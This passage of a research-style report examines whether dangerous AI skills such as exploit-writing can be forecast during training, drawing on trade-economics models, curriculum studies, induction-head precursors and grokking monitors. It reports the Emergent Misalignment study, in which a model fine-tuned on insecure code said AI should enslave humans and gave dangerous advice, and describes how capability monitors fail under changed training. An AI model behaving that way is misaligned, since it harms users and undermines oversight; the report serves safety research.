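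That agreement isn't independent evidence, because the researchers chose the values to match how full the table of countries and products was. The model did explain some patterns it hadn't been fitted to, including how many countries export each product. It did badly on how many products each country exports, because it assumes that all countries have the same chance of having any given input. Giving each country its own chance improved the match, but the researchers calculated those chances from the number of products each country exported. According to *Nestedness in complex networks* (2019), a later variant also better reproduces a basic feature of trade, that diversified countries tend to export what less diversified countries do and rarer products as well.

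More recent models differ from the formula at both ends of the curve. At the top, the formula implies that a country with every input would make every product. RCA couldn't show this even if it were true, because a country can't have an above-average share of its exports in every product. *The Theory of Economic Complexity* (Hidalgo and Stojkoski, 2025) keeps the rule that production needs its inputs together but allows each economy and each activity its own probabilities. In this model, the number of specialities rises with capability only up to a point. The most capable economies concentrate on complex products and have slightly fewer specialities than those just behind them. A simple count of activities would therefore miss the last stage of an economy's progress.

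Huang and Chen (2025), in *Across Time and (Product) Space*, object to the all-or-nothing rule itself. They also note that the 2011 model treats all inputs as alike, so it cannot explain why the product space has clusters such as clothing and electronics. In their own model, some inputs belong together, a country can partly make up for a missing one, and it can produce any amount of a product rather than simply making it or not. They report that the model reproduces both the shape of the product space and the mix of simple and complex goods that countries export.

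Hausmann and Hidalgo handled substitutes by treating two interchangeable inputs as a single input, and repeating this until no substitutes remain. This works for perfect substitutes, such as two equally good ports, but not for partial ones, such as a bad road that lets a factory operate at twice the cost. With partial substitutes, a product can start small and grow, which would give an observer some warning. The strength of the predicted jump therefore depends on how strictly a product needs all its inputs at once. That probably varies by product and can't be determined from trade data alone.

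### Likely next steps, uncertain dates and unseen inputs

Even the best candidates usually take many years to appear. The products on both of Lee and colleagues' lists had a 33.2% chance of appearing within ten years. If the chance is the same every year, that is about 4% a year, and half of the products would appear within about 17 years. Hidalgo and colleagues found that very close products had a 15% chance of appearing within five years, which is about 3% a year on the same assumption. The two rates may be similar partly by luck, since the studies used different data and definitions. Neither rate would help a government decide what to prepare for next year.

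Nomaler and Verspagen found that predictions generally improved as the forecast period grew from one year to six, perhaps because many short-term changes are just noise around the RCA threshold. Products that cross the threshold also often fail to stay above it. Among the most promising tenth of products in Lee and colleagues' data, 26.3% crossed it at least once in ten years, but only 11.9% stayed above it for three consecutive years. So a map can reasonably guide a choice among possible next steps, but it gives little idea of when a country will take one.

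If the hidden-input model is right, a count of the inputs a country still lacks should improve the dates, but nobody has such a count. Hausmann and Hidalgo infer that there are about 65 to 80 inputs without identifying any of them, and they ask in their conclusion whether these are personal skills, public services, social norms or something else. The obvious candidates don't fit well, since Hausmann and Hidalgo's measure of a country's complexity had a correlation of only 0.13 with years of schooling and 0.22 with the rule of law.

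*Economic Complexity Unfolded* (Utkovski, Pradier and colleagues, 2017) tries to recover the inputs with a statistical method that also estimates how many there are. The method groups products that tend to go together, and the researchers interpret each group as the result of a shared capability. These groups describe exports more neatly, but the method doesn't observe capabilities separately from products. If a country has trained welders but no industry yet uses them, its exports don't reveal them. A forecaster would want to count such unused inputs before a jump.

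Economists mostly have to observe what countries do, because they can't give ports to randomly chosen countries and see which industries follow. AI researchers can run the equivalent experiment by training copies of a model on one task and measuring how performance changes on nearby tasks in the map.

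## Does training on neighbouring tasks stay in the neighbourhood? Curriculum and transfer studies

Researchers were training networks on neighbouring tasks in sequence long before large language models existed. In curriculum learning, a developer orders the training examples, usually from easy to hard, so that each stage prepares the network for the next. Skill expansion resembles this, with whole tasks in place of examples. The bug-fixing company would like to learn from this research whether small steps make skills develop on a regular schedule, and whether training on one task changes ability at others.

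### What the order of examples changes

Elman (1993), in *Learning and development in neural networks*, trained small networks to predict the next word in sentences from an artificial language. In a sentence such as "boys who chase dogs see girls", the network has to match "see" to "boys", although another verb and noun come in between. A network trained on the full language from the start got many of these agreements wrong, even in sentences it had trained on. Elman then trained a network in five stages, starting with 10,000 simple sentences and replacing another 2,500 with complex ones at each later stage. This network learned the complex sentences and handled new ones well. Training also worked when the network was given the full language throughout but its memory was at first limited to three or four words.

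If this result were general, a developer could learn little from a failed attempt to teach a model something, because a different order might have succeeded. But later researchers found that similar networks could learn such languages without starting simple, and that holding back the complex sentences often slowed them down. Elman also knew of problems where a network needs all the data from the start, because it learns the wrong rule from part of it.

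Bengio, Louradour and colleagues (2009), in *Curriculum Learning*, gave the idea a formal definition. Let P(z) be the frequency of example z in the final training set, and let λ run from 0 at the start of training to 1 at the end. Each example has a weight W between 0 and 1, and the network trains on the mixture

Q_λ(z) ∝ W_λ(z) × P(z)

The sequence is a curriculum if no example's weight ever falls and the mixture keeps getting more varied, until every weight is 1. In other words, the developer adds harder examples without dropping the easy ones. (Elman's stages, which end with no simple sentences at all, wouldn't qualify.)

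In one of their experiments, a network learned to sort small images into rectangles, ellipses and triangles. With a curriculum, it first saw only squares, circles and equilateral triangles. Across 20 random seeds, the networks did best when they spent half of the maximum training time on these easy shapes. Networks that trained on both sets mixed together made significantly more errors, so the extra examples don't explain the improvement. The order of training affected the network's final accuracy as well as how fast it learned.

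The effects in language models are weaker. Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, trained Pythia models on 300 billion tokens, either in random order or sorted by a measure of linguistic difficulty, such as the age at which people usually learn the words. They used 14 statistics calculated from each checkpoint's parameters to divide training into five phases. The smallest models, with 14 million parameters, went through the same sequence of phases whatever the order of the data, but spent different amounts of time in each. The curricula also made late training more stable in small models, though this advantage had mostly disappeared by 410 million parameters.

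Results for individual skills were less consistent. Sorting the text by the variety of its verbs raised accuracy on one kind of question construction by about nine points on average, while sorting by word frequency lowered accuracy on phrases like "at most two" by about 14 points. A developer who changes the order of the data can therefore expect training to follow roughly the same course, but can't assume that each skill will reach the same accuracy as before. Five phases are also too coarse to show when a particular skill will emerge.

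### A regular order without a regular timetable

Models may learn skills in a similar order even when nobody designs a curriculum. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, gave 91 short tasks to checkpoints of open models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, and recorded when each model first reached a fixed accuracy. Copying came first, then simple changes to text, such as capitalising a word, then grammatical changes, then translation and other tasks that need knowledge, and finally a long tail of harder tasks.

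Across 45 pairs of models, the rank correlation between the orders in which the two models learned skills averaged 0.81 and never fell below 0.64. It was 0.87 for two models of the same size, one trained mainly on ordinary language and the other on much more code. This supports the view that gradual skill growth can be monitored, because a developer could use the order from one model to guess what the next one will learn.

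The dates varied, however, and the regular order depended on how Liu and colleagues defined arrival. When they replaced the fixed threshold with a certain share of each model's own best score, agreement between models fell substantially. They suggest that a weak model can reach that share of a poor best score very early, without having learned much. That seems right, which makes the fixed threshold the better choice. But anyone monitoring a new skill then has to choose a sensible threshold before seeing any model that has the skill.

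Economists studying exports could similarly predict likely next steps but not their dates. A curriculum might also make it more regular when skills arrive. Testing this would require training models from many random seeds, with and without a curriculum, and comparing how much the arrival times vary. The reinforcement-learning studies come fairly close because they repeat each run several times, but they report final scores instead of arrival times.

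### Training at the edge of what a model can do

In reinforcement learning, the difficulty of a task matters for a mechanical reason. With GRPO, a common method, the model attempts each problem several times, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, there is nothing to compare and the model learns nothing from that problem. With eight independent attempts, each succeeding with probability p,

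chance of a useful mixture = 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

Some reinforcement learning methods compare a model's attempts at the same task, so the model learns only when some attempts succeed and others fail. With eight attempts per task, the chance of such a mix is 99% when the model succeeds half the time, 57% when it succeeds one time in ten, 8% at one in a hundred, and below 1% at one in a thousand. A model that almost always fails at writing exploits would therefore barely improve by practising them. If training on neighbouring tasks raised its success rate from 0.1% to 10%, the same practice would provide a useful comparison about 70 times as often. The skill could then improve quickly after a long period of little change.

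*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a scale that could help with monitoring. It sorts problems by the number of attempts a model needs before its first correct answer: 1, 2 to 8, 9 to 32, 33 to 256, or more than 256. A model that needs about 100 attempts to write an exploit would almost certainly fail an ordinary test that allows one attempt. A monitor using the scale would see that the exploit was hard but already within reach of training.

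Faro, Bogunovic and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Learning*, built a system that keeps generating new problems at the edge of a model's ability. One of their tasks was to calculate exact probabilities for dice rolls, which gets harder with more dice or more faces. The system scores each problem by a quantity they call regret. For s successes in n attempts,

regret = 1 − s/n if s is at least 1, and 0 if s is 0

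A problem the model solves once in eight attempts has a regret score of 0.875, one it solves seven times scores 0.125, and one it never solves scores 0. The system practises mostly at difficulty levels with high average regret. It also creates new levels by slightly changing one setting of an existing level, such as the number of dice.

After 500 training steps, the model solved 71.8% of test problems at difficulty levels it had never trained on. The other methods, most of which chose from a fixed set of difficulty levels, stopped improving after 100 to 200 steps, and the best of them reached 33.3%. On the hard problems, the model solved 72.6%, compared with less than 5.5% for the other methods.

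Faro and colleagues then removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. Accuracy was 62.5% with small changes to existing levels and no random jumps to new ones, but only 33.5% with random jumps and no small changes. Many small steps therefore improved the model much more than occasional large ones, much as the simulated countries reached the core of the product space through a series of modest moves.

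This is awkward for anyone trying to forecast from a plateau. A developer using one of the other methods could reasonably have concluded that the model was near its limit on dice problems, when a better choice of practice problems would have more than doubled its score. (The gain was smaller on a number puzzle, from 44.7% to 50.9% after 200 steps.)

Training of this kind can also make progress harder to see. If the system always moves on to problems the model solves about half the time, the success rate during training may stay close to half while the model gets much better. The developer needs a fixed test, or at least a record of how hard the practice problems have become.

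Developers can also raise the difficulty of training tasks too far. Li, Chen and Lu (2026), in *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems and ran each curriculum with three seeds.

| Problems the model trained on | Test accuracy, average of three runs |
|---|---|
| Solved 3 to 5 times in 8, throughout | 64.5% |
| Moving up in stages to those solved 2 to 4 times in 8 | 65.9% |
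| Moving up again to those solved 1 to 3 times in 8 | 64.1% |

The differences are small, though they went in the same direction in all three runs. Parashar, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning*, found that a model needs easy tasks at first, but that trainers then have to phase them out to prevent overfitting. The 2009 definition would not allow easy tasks to be phased out.

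Li and colleagues also followed 1,495 problems through a training run without a curriculum. The ranking from easiest to hardest stayed fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.81 between the start and the end. But 53% of the problems changed direction at least once, becoming easier and then harder or the reverse, counting only changes of at least 12.5 percentage points.

Much of that is probably noise, so it is less alarming than it sounds for a monitor that follows a single test. They measured each success rate from 32 attempts. For a problem the model solves half the time, the difference between two such measurements has a standard error of about 12.5 points, so changes of that size are common by chance. When they required changes of at least 25 points, only 5% of problems reversed. The bug-fixing company would have the same problem if it tried to find a trend from 32 attempts at one exploit.

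These studies don't show that a curriculum makes results more consistent. On the number puzzle, Faro and colleagues' system varied less between seeds than any other method, with a spread of 0.5 points compared with 1.7 to 8.1 for the others. On dice it varied the most, with a spread of 6.2 points. Li and colleagues' best curriculum also varied more than training only at medium difficulty. So there is good evidence that a well-chosen curriculum helps a model learn more, and sometimes much more, but little reason to expect it to help a developer predict when a skill will appear.

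### Drawing a map of skills

Most of these experiments varied the difficulty of a single task. To judge whether moving from bug fixing to security review brings a model close to being able to write exploits, the company needs a map of how different tasks are related.

The most direct way to draw one is to measure transfer. Chen, Roberts and colleagues did this in *Skill-it!* (2023), which, as Liu and colleagues explain, represents skills as a network with arrows between them. An arrow runs from skill A to skill B if training on A reduces the amount of data a model needs to learn B. One could measure the strength of the arrow as

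saving = 1 − (examples of B needed after training on A) / (examples of B needed without A)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model needs 1,000 examples to learn to write exploits, but only 400, or 60% fewer, if it has first learned to review code. If learning to write exploits first reduces the examples needed for code review from 1,000 to 900, that is only 10% fewer. The company would then know that learning code review helps the model learn to write exploits much more than the reverse.

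Mapping transfer between fifty tasks would take 2,450 training runs, one for each ordered pair, and preferably several seeds per pair. A company worried about five dangerous skills could measure only the transfer into those five, which would take about 250 runs. It might still have to repeat the work for a larger model, because transfer between the same tasks may differ.

An easier method is to collect benchmark scores for many models and treat two skills as close if the same models do well at both. This is nearer to how economists calculate proximity, but it can seriously mislead because large models are better than small ones at nearly everything. If two skills each have a correlation of 0.9 with model size and nothing else in common, they will have a correlation of 0.81 with each other (0.9 × 0.9). They would look like close neighbours on a map, even though training on one might not improve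 the other.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* examines this problem using factor analysis, which psychologists use to look for a few underlying abilities behind many test scores. Applied to language models, it tends to produce one dominant factor, which appears to be mostly a proxy for parameter count. Psychologists don't have this problem because people have no comparable measure of size that predicts their scores on almost every test. When the thesis accounted for size separately, the dominant factor disappeared, and the remaining ability estimates predicted scores on new benchmarks better than Ruan and colleagues' method did. Economists made a similar correction when they compared each of Sweden's new exports with Sweden's other options.

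Removing the effect of size doesn't solve the shortage of data. The 77 models that Ruan and colleagues analysed came from only 21 families, and models in the same family usually share much of their data and training recipe. The effective number of independent cases is therefore probably closer to 21 than to 77, and even about 170 countries were too few to map exports reliably. Developers also copy one another. If most of them add mathematics and code to their training data at the same time, scores in the two will rise together even if neither skill helps the other. The map would then give wrong predictions for a developer who added only one of them.

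Even the estimated number of underlying abilities differs between analyses. Liu and colleagues mention one analysis of 29 models and 27 tasks that found three factors, and another of 60 models and 44 tasks that found eight.

A search found no published product-space map of AI models' abilities. *Mapping AI Economic Complexity* (2026) maps the AI-related goods that countries export, not what AI models can do.

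Liu and colleagues also mapped tasks by their models' internal activity. For each task, they averaged this activity just before the model gave a correct answer, and treated tasks with similar averages as neighbours. They then hid the learning curve of one task that combined simpler ones, and predicted it from the curves of its neighbours. The predictions explained between 68% and 84% of the variation, depending on the model, with a typical error of 7 to 20 percentage points in accuracy.

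This is the best evidence here that a map of AI skills can predict something about training. But the method uses only prompts the model answers correctly, so it can't place a skill on the map if the model doesn't have it yet, a gap it shares with the product space.

### How far the effects of training spread

Mathematics is well suited to reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers, so many developers have trained models heavily on it. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) compared more than 20 open reasoning models that had become good at mathematics and found that some had also improved at tasks such as science questions, coding, planning and conversation, but others had not.

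How training on one task affects others seems to depend on the training method. In a controlled comparison in the same paper, models that practised mathematics through reinforcement learning also improved in other subjects, while models fine-tuned on worked solutions often got worse at them. If this holds more widely, adjacency would depend on the training method as well as on the two tasks, and two companies that extended their models to the same new task could need to test for quite different side effects.

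A more direct test of the bug-fixing company's problem came in October 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, an upgrade of its Kimi K3 model. Moonshot planned to let anyone download the model, so it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also had a version trained without those cuts. Both versions took Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws.

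| Model | Exploit tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro with cyberattack material removed | 81% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |

Removing the training material doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the score still rose by 47.7 points over K3, compared with 57.2 points without the cuts, so about five-sixths of the improvement didn't depend on the material Moonshot removed. The model probably learned to exploit software mostly from its other training. This fits with Mythos Preview, which became good at security work without training for it.

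The improvement could also have come from relevant material that the cuts missed, or K3 may already have known a lot about hacking that further training helped it use. In the second case, some of the improvement would be better elicitation of an old skill. An experiment that removed the ordinary coding tasks and kept the hacking material would help distinguish these explanations.

It is also hard to tell how closely the training tasks resembled the dangerous skill. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot said it had trained the model on hundreds of kinds of task at once, with much more reinforcement learning than before. Gradual expansion would instead extend a model to one neighbouring task and then stop to test it. The bug-fixing company can't use the result to predict how much its next step will add to exploit-writing, but the result does show that leaving a dangerous skill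 out of the training plan doesn't keep that skill low.

This is good evidence for the hidden-generalization view's claim that abilities spread, but poor evidence for its claim that they stay hidden. Moonshot saw the 81% because it tested for exploits. A company that tested only fixing, patching and reviewing would have released a similar model without knowing about this ability.

The effects of training can also spread to behaviour that has nothing to do with ability. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which a user asked for code and the assistant supplied code with security holes, without mentioning them. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these questions, they classed about a fifth of its answers as misaligned. For example, it said that AI should enslave humans,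 or gave dangerous advice. The original model gave no such answers to the same questions.

In a control experiment, the users in the training examples explained that they needed the insecure code for a computer security class. The code was the same, but the effect on unrelated questions did not appear. In the original experiment, the model had apparently learned something about harming the user as well as about code. Someone who grouped tasks by subject would have put insecure code in a different group from questions about the future of humanity, and would have had no reason to test for a connection.

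Betley and colleagues' result counts against the idea that a developer can find the effects of a training step by testing only similar tasks. They measured the model's tendencies, so the result doesn't show that narrow training creates new capabilities. The visible-growth view is compatible with this result, but it requires a wide range of tests at every step, including tests on subjects that seem unrelated to the training.

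### Skills that combine

A model may also gain a new ability by combining skills it learned separately. Okawa, Lubana and colleagues, in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023), studied this in small image generators, using pictures that varied in shape, colour and size. They left some combinations out of the training data, which might include large red circles, small red circles, large blue circles and large red triangles, but no small blue triangles. With enough training, the networks could produce combinations missing from the data.

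This ability appeared rather suddenly because the picture is right only if every attribute is right, just as the 30-token answer needs every token and a product needs every input. Unlike the economists, Okawa and colleagues knew what the components were and could track each one's improvement.

Liu and colleagues looked for the same pattern in language models. They built 38 of their tasks by chaining simpler ones, such as changing "run" to "running" and then putting it in capitals. In 54 of 76 cases, the models learned the combined task no earlier than its components. In 19 cases they learned it before one of them, and in three cases before both.

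A result of 54 out of 76 is encouraging for the precursor view but not good enough. If the company waited to raise an alarm until a model had all the known components of a skill, the alarm would have come too late in 22 of these 76 cases, or 29%. Because the checkpoints were about 20 billion tokens apart, some of the 54 may also have been ties, which give no warning. However, the true figure could be better, because all three of the most surprising cases involved the same component, picking out the first letter of a word, and that test may have been harder than the skill it was supposed to measure.

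A model with ten separately tested skills can combine them in 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. Most of these combinations will be useless or harmless, but the company can't test them all with equal care.

Combining tasks may be partly a general skill. When Liu and colleagues predicted the learning curves of combined tasks, their error was on average 13.5 percentage points higher if they used only simple tasks than if they also used other combined tasks. So the combined tasks had something in common that their components didn't capture. A model that gets better at what they share could improve on many of the 45 pairs at about the same time, which is close to what the hidden-generalization view predicts.

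A developer can look for that improvement without guessing which pair of skills is dangerous. The bug-fixing company could pick a few dozen harmless combinations of skills, keep them out of training, and test every checkpoint on them. If those scores rose faster than the scores for the separate skills, the company would have reason to examine exploit-writing more closely before adding the next task.

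## Can signals inside a model forecast a skill during training?

Besides tracking test scores, a developer can run text through each checkpoint of a model during training and measure the activity in every layer. These measurements could reveal a precursor to a skill while its test scores are still flat. The best evidence for this comes from a very simple skill, continuing a pattern that has already appeared in the text.

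### How a model continues a repeated pattern

Modern language models are transformers, networks that process text through a stack of layers, each containing several attention heads. At every token, an attention head assigns a weight to that token and each earlier one, then copies information from them in proportion to the weights. The table of these weights is called the head's attention pattern. During training, many heads specialise in picking out particular kinds of token.

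If a text mentions "Ada Kowalski" and, a page later, "Ada" again, a model can predict "Kowalski" next even if the name never appeared in its training data. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) explains how two attention heads in different layers do this together. A previous-token head adds to each token a record of the token before it, so "Kowalski" is marked as following "Ada". At the second "Ada", an induction head in a later layer puts most of its attention weight on the token with the matching record and makes that token a more likely prediction. This works for any pair of tokens, including random ones.

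The induction head can't find "Kowalski" without the previous-token head's record, so the previous-token head is a precursor, not just something that tends to appear at about the same time. Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. Those with more than one layer formed induction heads in a short period early in training, and in the same period became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. The training loss showed only a small bump.

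They also tested whether the missing ingredient was holding the skill back. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, describes how they changed the architecture so that information about the previous token was available without a separate head. One-layer models then gained an ability they otherwise never develop, and deeper models gained it sooner.

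### Progress that test scores miss

Researchers had already seen hidden progress in grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and then, much later, suddenly starts getting new examples right. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, 2022) studied networks that had to discover which few bits of a long string determined the answer. The networks' performance improved abruptly, but a mathematical analysis showed that training had been strengthening the right solution all along, without visibly changing the loss or the error rate.

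Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) observed such progress directly in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers as if on a clock with 113 hours, using 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon got those right but did badly on the others until about epoch 10,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%.

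The researchers analysed the finished network and found that it turned each number into a rotation around a circle and added the rotations, using five frequencies. They then measured how well each earlier checkpoint did when they kept only those five frequencies in its output. The general method formed between roughly epochs 1,400 and 9,400. Accuracy on new sums jumped only afterwards, as training removed the memorised answers.

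A monitor could therefore have detected progress thousands of epochs before the jump. But Nanda and colleagues needed the finished network to know which frequencies to look for. They also didn't know how much of the method had to form before the jump, and they say they had no way to predict its timing.

### Why a skill comes early in one run and never in another

Baherwani and colleagues found that Pythia models learned to continue a repeated sequence at widely varying times, and that some small ones never did. To find out what changed when a model learned this, they took the last checkpoint that lacked the skill and the first one that had it. They gave both checkpoints the same prompt and replaced the earlier one's attention patterns with the later one's, one head at a time. This identified the heads that mattered most.

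Replacing the attention patterns of up to 16 of these heads gave the earlier model most of the skill. One head had learned to attend to the previous token and another to the token it should copy, and the skill required both. The method also worked on other tasks, including identifying who receives something in a sentence. The earlier model apparently already had most of what it needed, but its heads attended to the wrong places.

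That explains the jump but doesn't forecast it, because the replacement patterns came from the next checkpoint. It does suggest that attention patterns are worth monitoring. In an artificial task where each output depended on three of 16 inputs, the loss fell in sudden drops. Baherwani and colleagues traced one drop to two attention heads learning which inputs mattered for a single output. When they built the correct attention pattern into the network, it learned the task smoothly and almost at once.

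Whether a model learns a skill at all can also depend on chance. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, with 200 random seeds at each model size, and tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes, some models succeeded and the others largely failed, with few in between. Once models were large enough to learn the task at all, the share that succeeded rose fairly gradually with size.

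Suppose that 30% of training runs produce a skill at one model size, 45% at the next and 60% at the one after. The most likely result for a developer who trains one model of each size is two failures followed by a success. The developer will probably conclude that the skill requires the largest size, even though 30% of runs at the smallest size produce it.

The same paper reports similar splits in more realistic settings. The researchers reset the final layers of a half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model 80 times and trained each copy on news articles mixed with exam questions. With 10% exam questions, some copies scored close to zero, while the others scored at or above 25%, the level expected from guessing among four options. The copies differed mainly in whether they had learned to answer in the right format. The split was cleaner among small models trained to turn statements into questions.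 Most of the six-layer models got every test sentence right, but some got every one wrong, because they had learned a different rule that fitted the training examples equally well.

A developer therefore can't determine from an earlier run alone, even one with the same recipe, whether the current run will acquire a skill. The forecast has to use measurements from the current run.

### What the settings predict before training starts

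Some of the timing is predictable without looking inside the model. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that it depends mainly on the batch size B, the number of sequences the model sees in each update, and the context length C, the number of tokens in each sequence:

steps until induction heads form = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

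Doubling the batch size makes induction heads form 23% earlier, measured in steps, and doubling the context length makes them form 35% earlier. The formula fitted models of 50 million to 7 billion parameters, with a correlation of 0.986 between the predicted and observed numbers of training tokens. This is the closest work to a large-scale test of forecasting for induction heads.

A correlation that high can still leave sizeable errors, because the settings varied so widely. For Pythia's batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, the formula gives about step 390, but Howe found almost no sign of the skill in Pythia models at step 512. Some of the difference may come from definitions, since the formula estimates when a head's score first starts to rise.

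Different definitions may also explain why two studies seem to disagree about model size. Aoyama and colleagues found that size made no significant difference to when the heads formed, whereas Baherwani and colleagues found that larger models learned their tasks earlier. But they counted a skill as learned only once the right token was the model's top choice. A small model may form the heads about as early as a large one, then take much longer to rely on them.

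Theory doesn't yet reliably predict the timing either. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* that the time induction heads take to form in a simplified transformer grows with the square of the context length. In ordinary language training, however, they form in fewer steps when contexts are longer. Aoyama and colleagues think this is because longer contexts put more tokens into each update.

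### A separate forecast for each run

The formula gives the same learning time for every seed, so it can't be used to predict which of two otherwise identical runs will learn first. To test whether that order can be predicted, Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language in which some sequences were repeated. The models learned to continue the repetitions at different times, between steps 5,650 and 7,400.

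The precursor alarm went off when a head in the first layer reached a score of 0.10 for attending to the previous token, a median of 975 steps before the skill appeared. Howe used half of the runs to estimate how much the forecasts varied, then predicted a 300-step range for when the skill would appear in each of the other 15. It appeared within the predicted range in all 15 runs.

To count false alarms, Howe trained models that could not learn the skill. Ten saw the same language without any repetition, and five had only one layer. The rule was then fixed in writing and applied to new settings, with these results:

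| Test | Skill arrived in the predicted range | False alarms in blocked runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same settings, new seeds | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Wider network, less repetition | 10 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| Different artificial language | 9 of 10 | 0 of 3 |

The ranges were meant to be right 90% of the time, so they should miss one time in ten. The rule could have failed publicly, and it did fail in later tests.

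### A language built to cause false alarms

The clean record was suspect because, in the original language, a previous-token head helped only with continuing repetitions, so it never formed without them. Howe therefore built a language in which knowing the previous token also helped with ordinary prediction. In that language, the simple rule raised a false alarm in all ten runs where the model couldn't learn the skill, between steps 650 and 4,400.

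A combined rule fixed this by raising an alarm only if the previous-token score was high and the model also showed a slight improvement at continuing repetitions in the same test. The slight improvement wasn't reliable alone, since it briefly set off early alarms in two of the ten runs that learned the skill. The combined rule produced no false alarms in ten blocked runs in either language. In the new language, it also put the ten successful runs in exactly the right order, with a median lead of 1,900 steps.

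The correctly chosen rule raised no false alarms in any of the 33 blocked runs in the language experiments. This doesn't establish a false-alarm rate below 5%, the limit Howe set, because a monitor with a true rate of 5% would raise no false alarms in 33 runs about 18% of the time (0.95^33).

The bug-fixing company faces much the same problem as the developer of a model trained on the misleading language. Tracing how data moves through a program may be an ingredient of exploit-writing, but it also helps with fixing bugs, so a model will probably learn it whether or not it learns to write exploits. An alarm based on that ingredient could go off for every model the company trains. Expanding into neighbouring tasks makes this more likely, because training rewards the ingredients those tasks share most often. The company would also need to check for an early sign of exploit-writing itself, such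 as a small rise in the probability the model gives to the steps of a known exploit.

### Turning an alarm into a date

The first version of the timing rule predicted that the skill would appear 975 steps after the alarm. It still worked for the wider network and the new language, but only because those changes left the overall pace of learning about the same. When Howe halved the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters, the gap between alarm and skill became 2.27 times as long, or about 2,200 steps. The rule would have predicted the skill more than 1,200 steps too early. Halving the batch size had a similar effect.

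The proportion was much steadier than the number of steps. Over 80 runs, the median alarm came 84.3% of the way to the skill, which gives

step at which the skill appears ≈ 1.19 × step of the alarm

If the alarm comes at step 5,000, the skill should therefore appear at about step 5,950. Before a new test, Howe fixed the range of multipliers at 1.11 to 1.36, so in this example the skill would appear between steps 5,550 and 6,800. All five runs at a new learning rate fell within the range.

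The new range is about four times as wide as the original 300 steps, so the forecast handles changes in training better but is less exact. Nobody knows why the alarm comes about five-sixths of the way through, or whether the proportion would differ for another skill. A developer could measure the proportion for a new skill only by training several models that acquire it, which is a problem if the skill is dangerous.

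### Monitors that fail when the recipe changes

In the other half of the project, Howe tested monitors on 466 grokking runs, some on arithmetic and some on images of handwritten digits. In the image runs, one monitor tracked the weight norm, a measure of the overall size of a network's parameters. In ordinary training, the norm predicted well when the network would start to generalise. In runs where Howe held the norm at chosen values, the median warning fell to zero because the norm was no longer related to how close the network was to generalising.

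A more sophisticated monitor combined several signals. On ordinary runs it gave a median warning of 10,400 steps, about 60% of the delay before generalisation, with no false alarms on runs that had learned the wrong structure. It also failed when the training changed, because the change disrupted the signals that had helped it avoid false alarms. A simpler measure of useful structure inside the network kept working, with median warnings of 4,400 to 16,400 steps, but was more prone to false alarms on runs that only looked promising.

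Howe improved the monitor by adding a limit based on earlier experiments, which had shown the range of weight norms that allow a network to generalise. The new monitor ignored signs of progress outside that range and still gave 12,400 steps of warning under the changed training. Thresholds fitted to past runs, by contrast, didn't transfer between arithmetic and images in either direction.

This is a serious problem for skill expansion, which deliberately changes the training recipe. If the company tunes a monitor during bug-fixing training, good results at that stage give little assurance that the monitor will work for security review. The company would have to test it again after each substantial change, including on models that can't learn the skill.

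Some cases may not allow a good monitor. In one set of arithmetic runs, no monitor gave useful warnings while keeping false alarms below 5%. Networks that never generalised showed more apparent progress than successful networks showed just before their jump.

### Why public models can't test these forecasts

Public checkpoints confirm that the precursor appears before the skill. Howe found that Pythia models had a clear previous-token head at step 512 but could barely continue repetitions, and that they had learned to do so by step 1,000. Two generations of OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, showed the same order. One generation had the precursor but not the skill after a billion training tokens.

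The next saved checkpoint of that model came 20 billion tokens later, but forecasting a jump in a particular run requires frequent checkpoints around the jump and several runs that differ only in seed. Howe notes that the standard public suites have one run per configuration. All five Pythia suites tested also jumped between the same two checkpoints, so there were no differences in timing to predict.

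*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) released the extra seeds that Baherwani and colleagues used, for a total of 50 runs, but the checkpoints near the jump are still only at steps 512, 1,000 and 2,000. In Howe's experiment, the slowest run took 1.31 times as long as the fastest. With that spread, if the fastest Pythia run learned the skill at step 700, the slowest would learn it at about step 917. Both steps fall between the checkpoints at 512 and 1,000, so all ten runs would appear to learn the skill at the same time.

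van der Wal and colleagues mention that another group trained ten 7-billion-parameter models from different seeds and analysed 21 checkpoints of each, but did not release them. Their own results on the smaller models are fairly encouraging for monitoring. Average scores began to improve at around step 1,000 for nearly every size and seed, and only two of the 50 runs stood out as abnormal in their final accuracy. Averages over many questions can easily hide the scatter that Baherwani and colleagues saw on individual prompts, though, and a dangerous skill may be more like an individual prompt.

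### Signals that don't depend on a known mechanism

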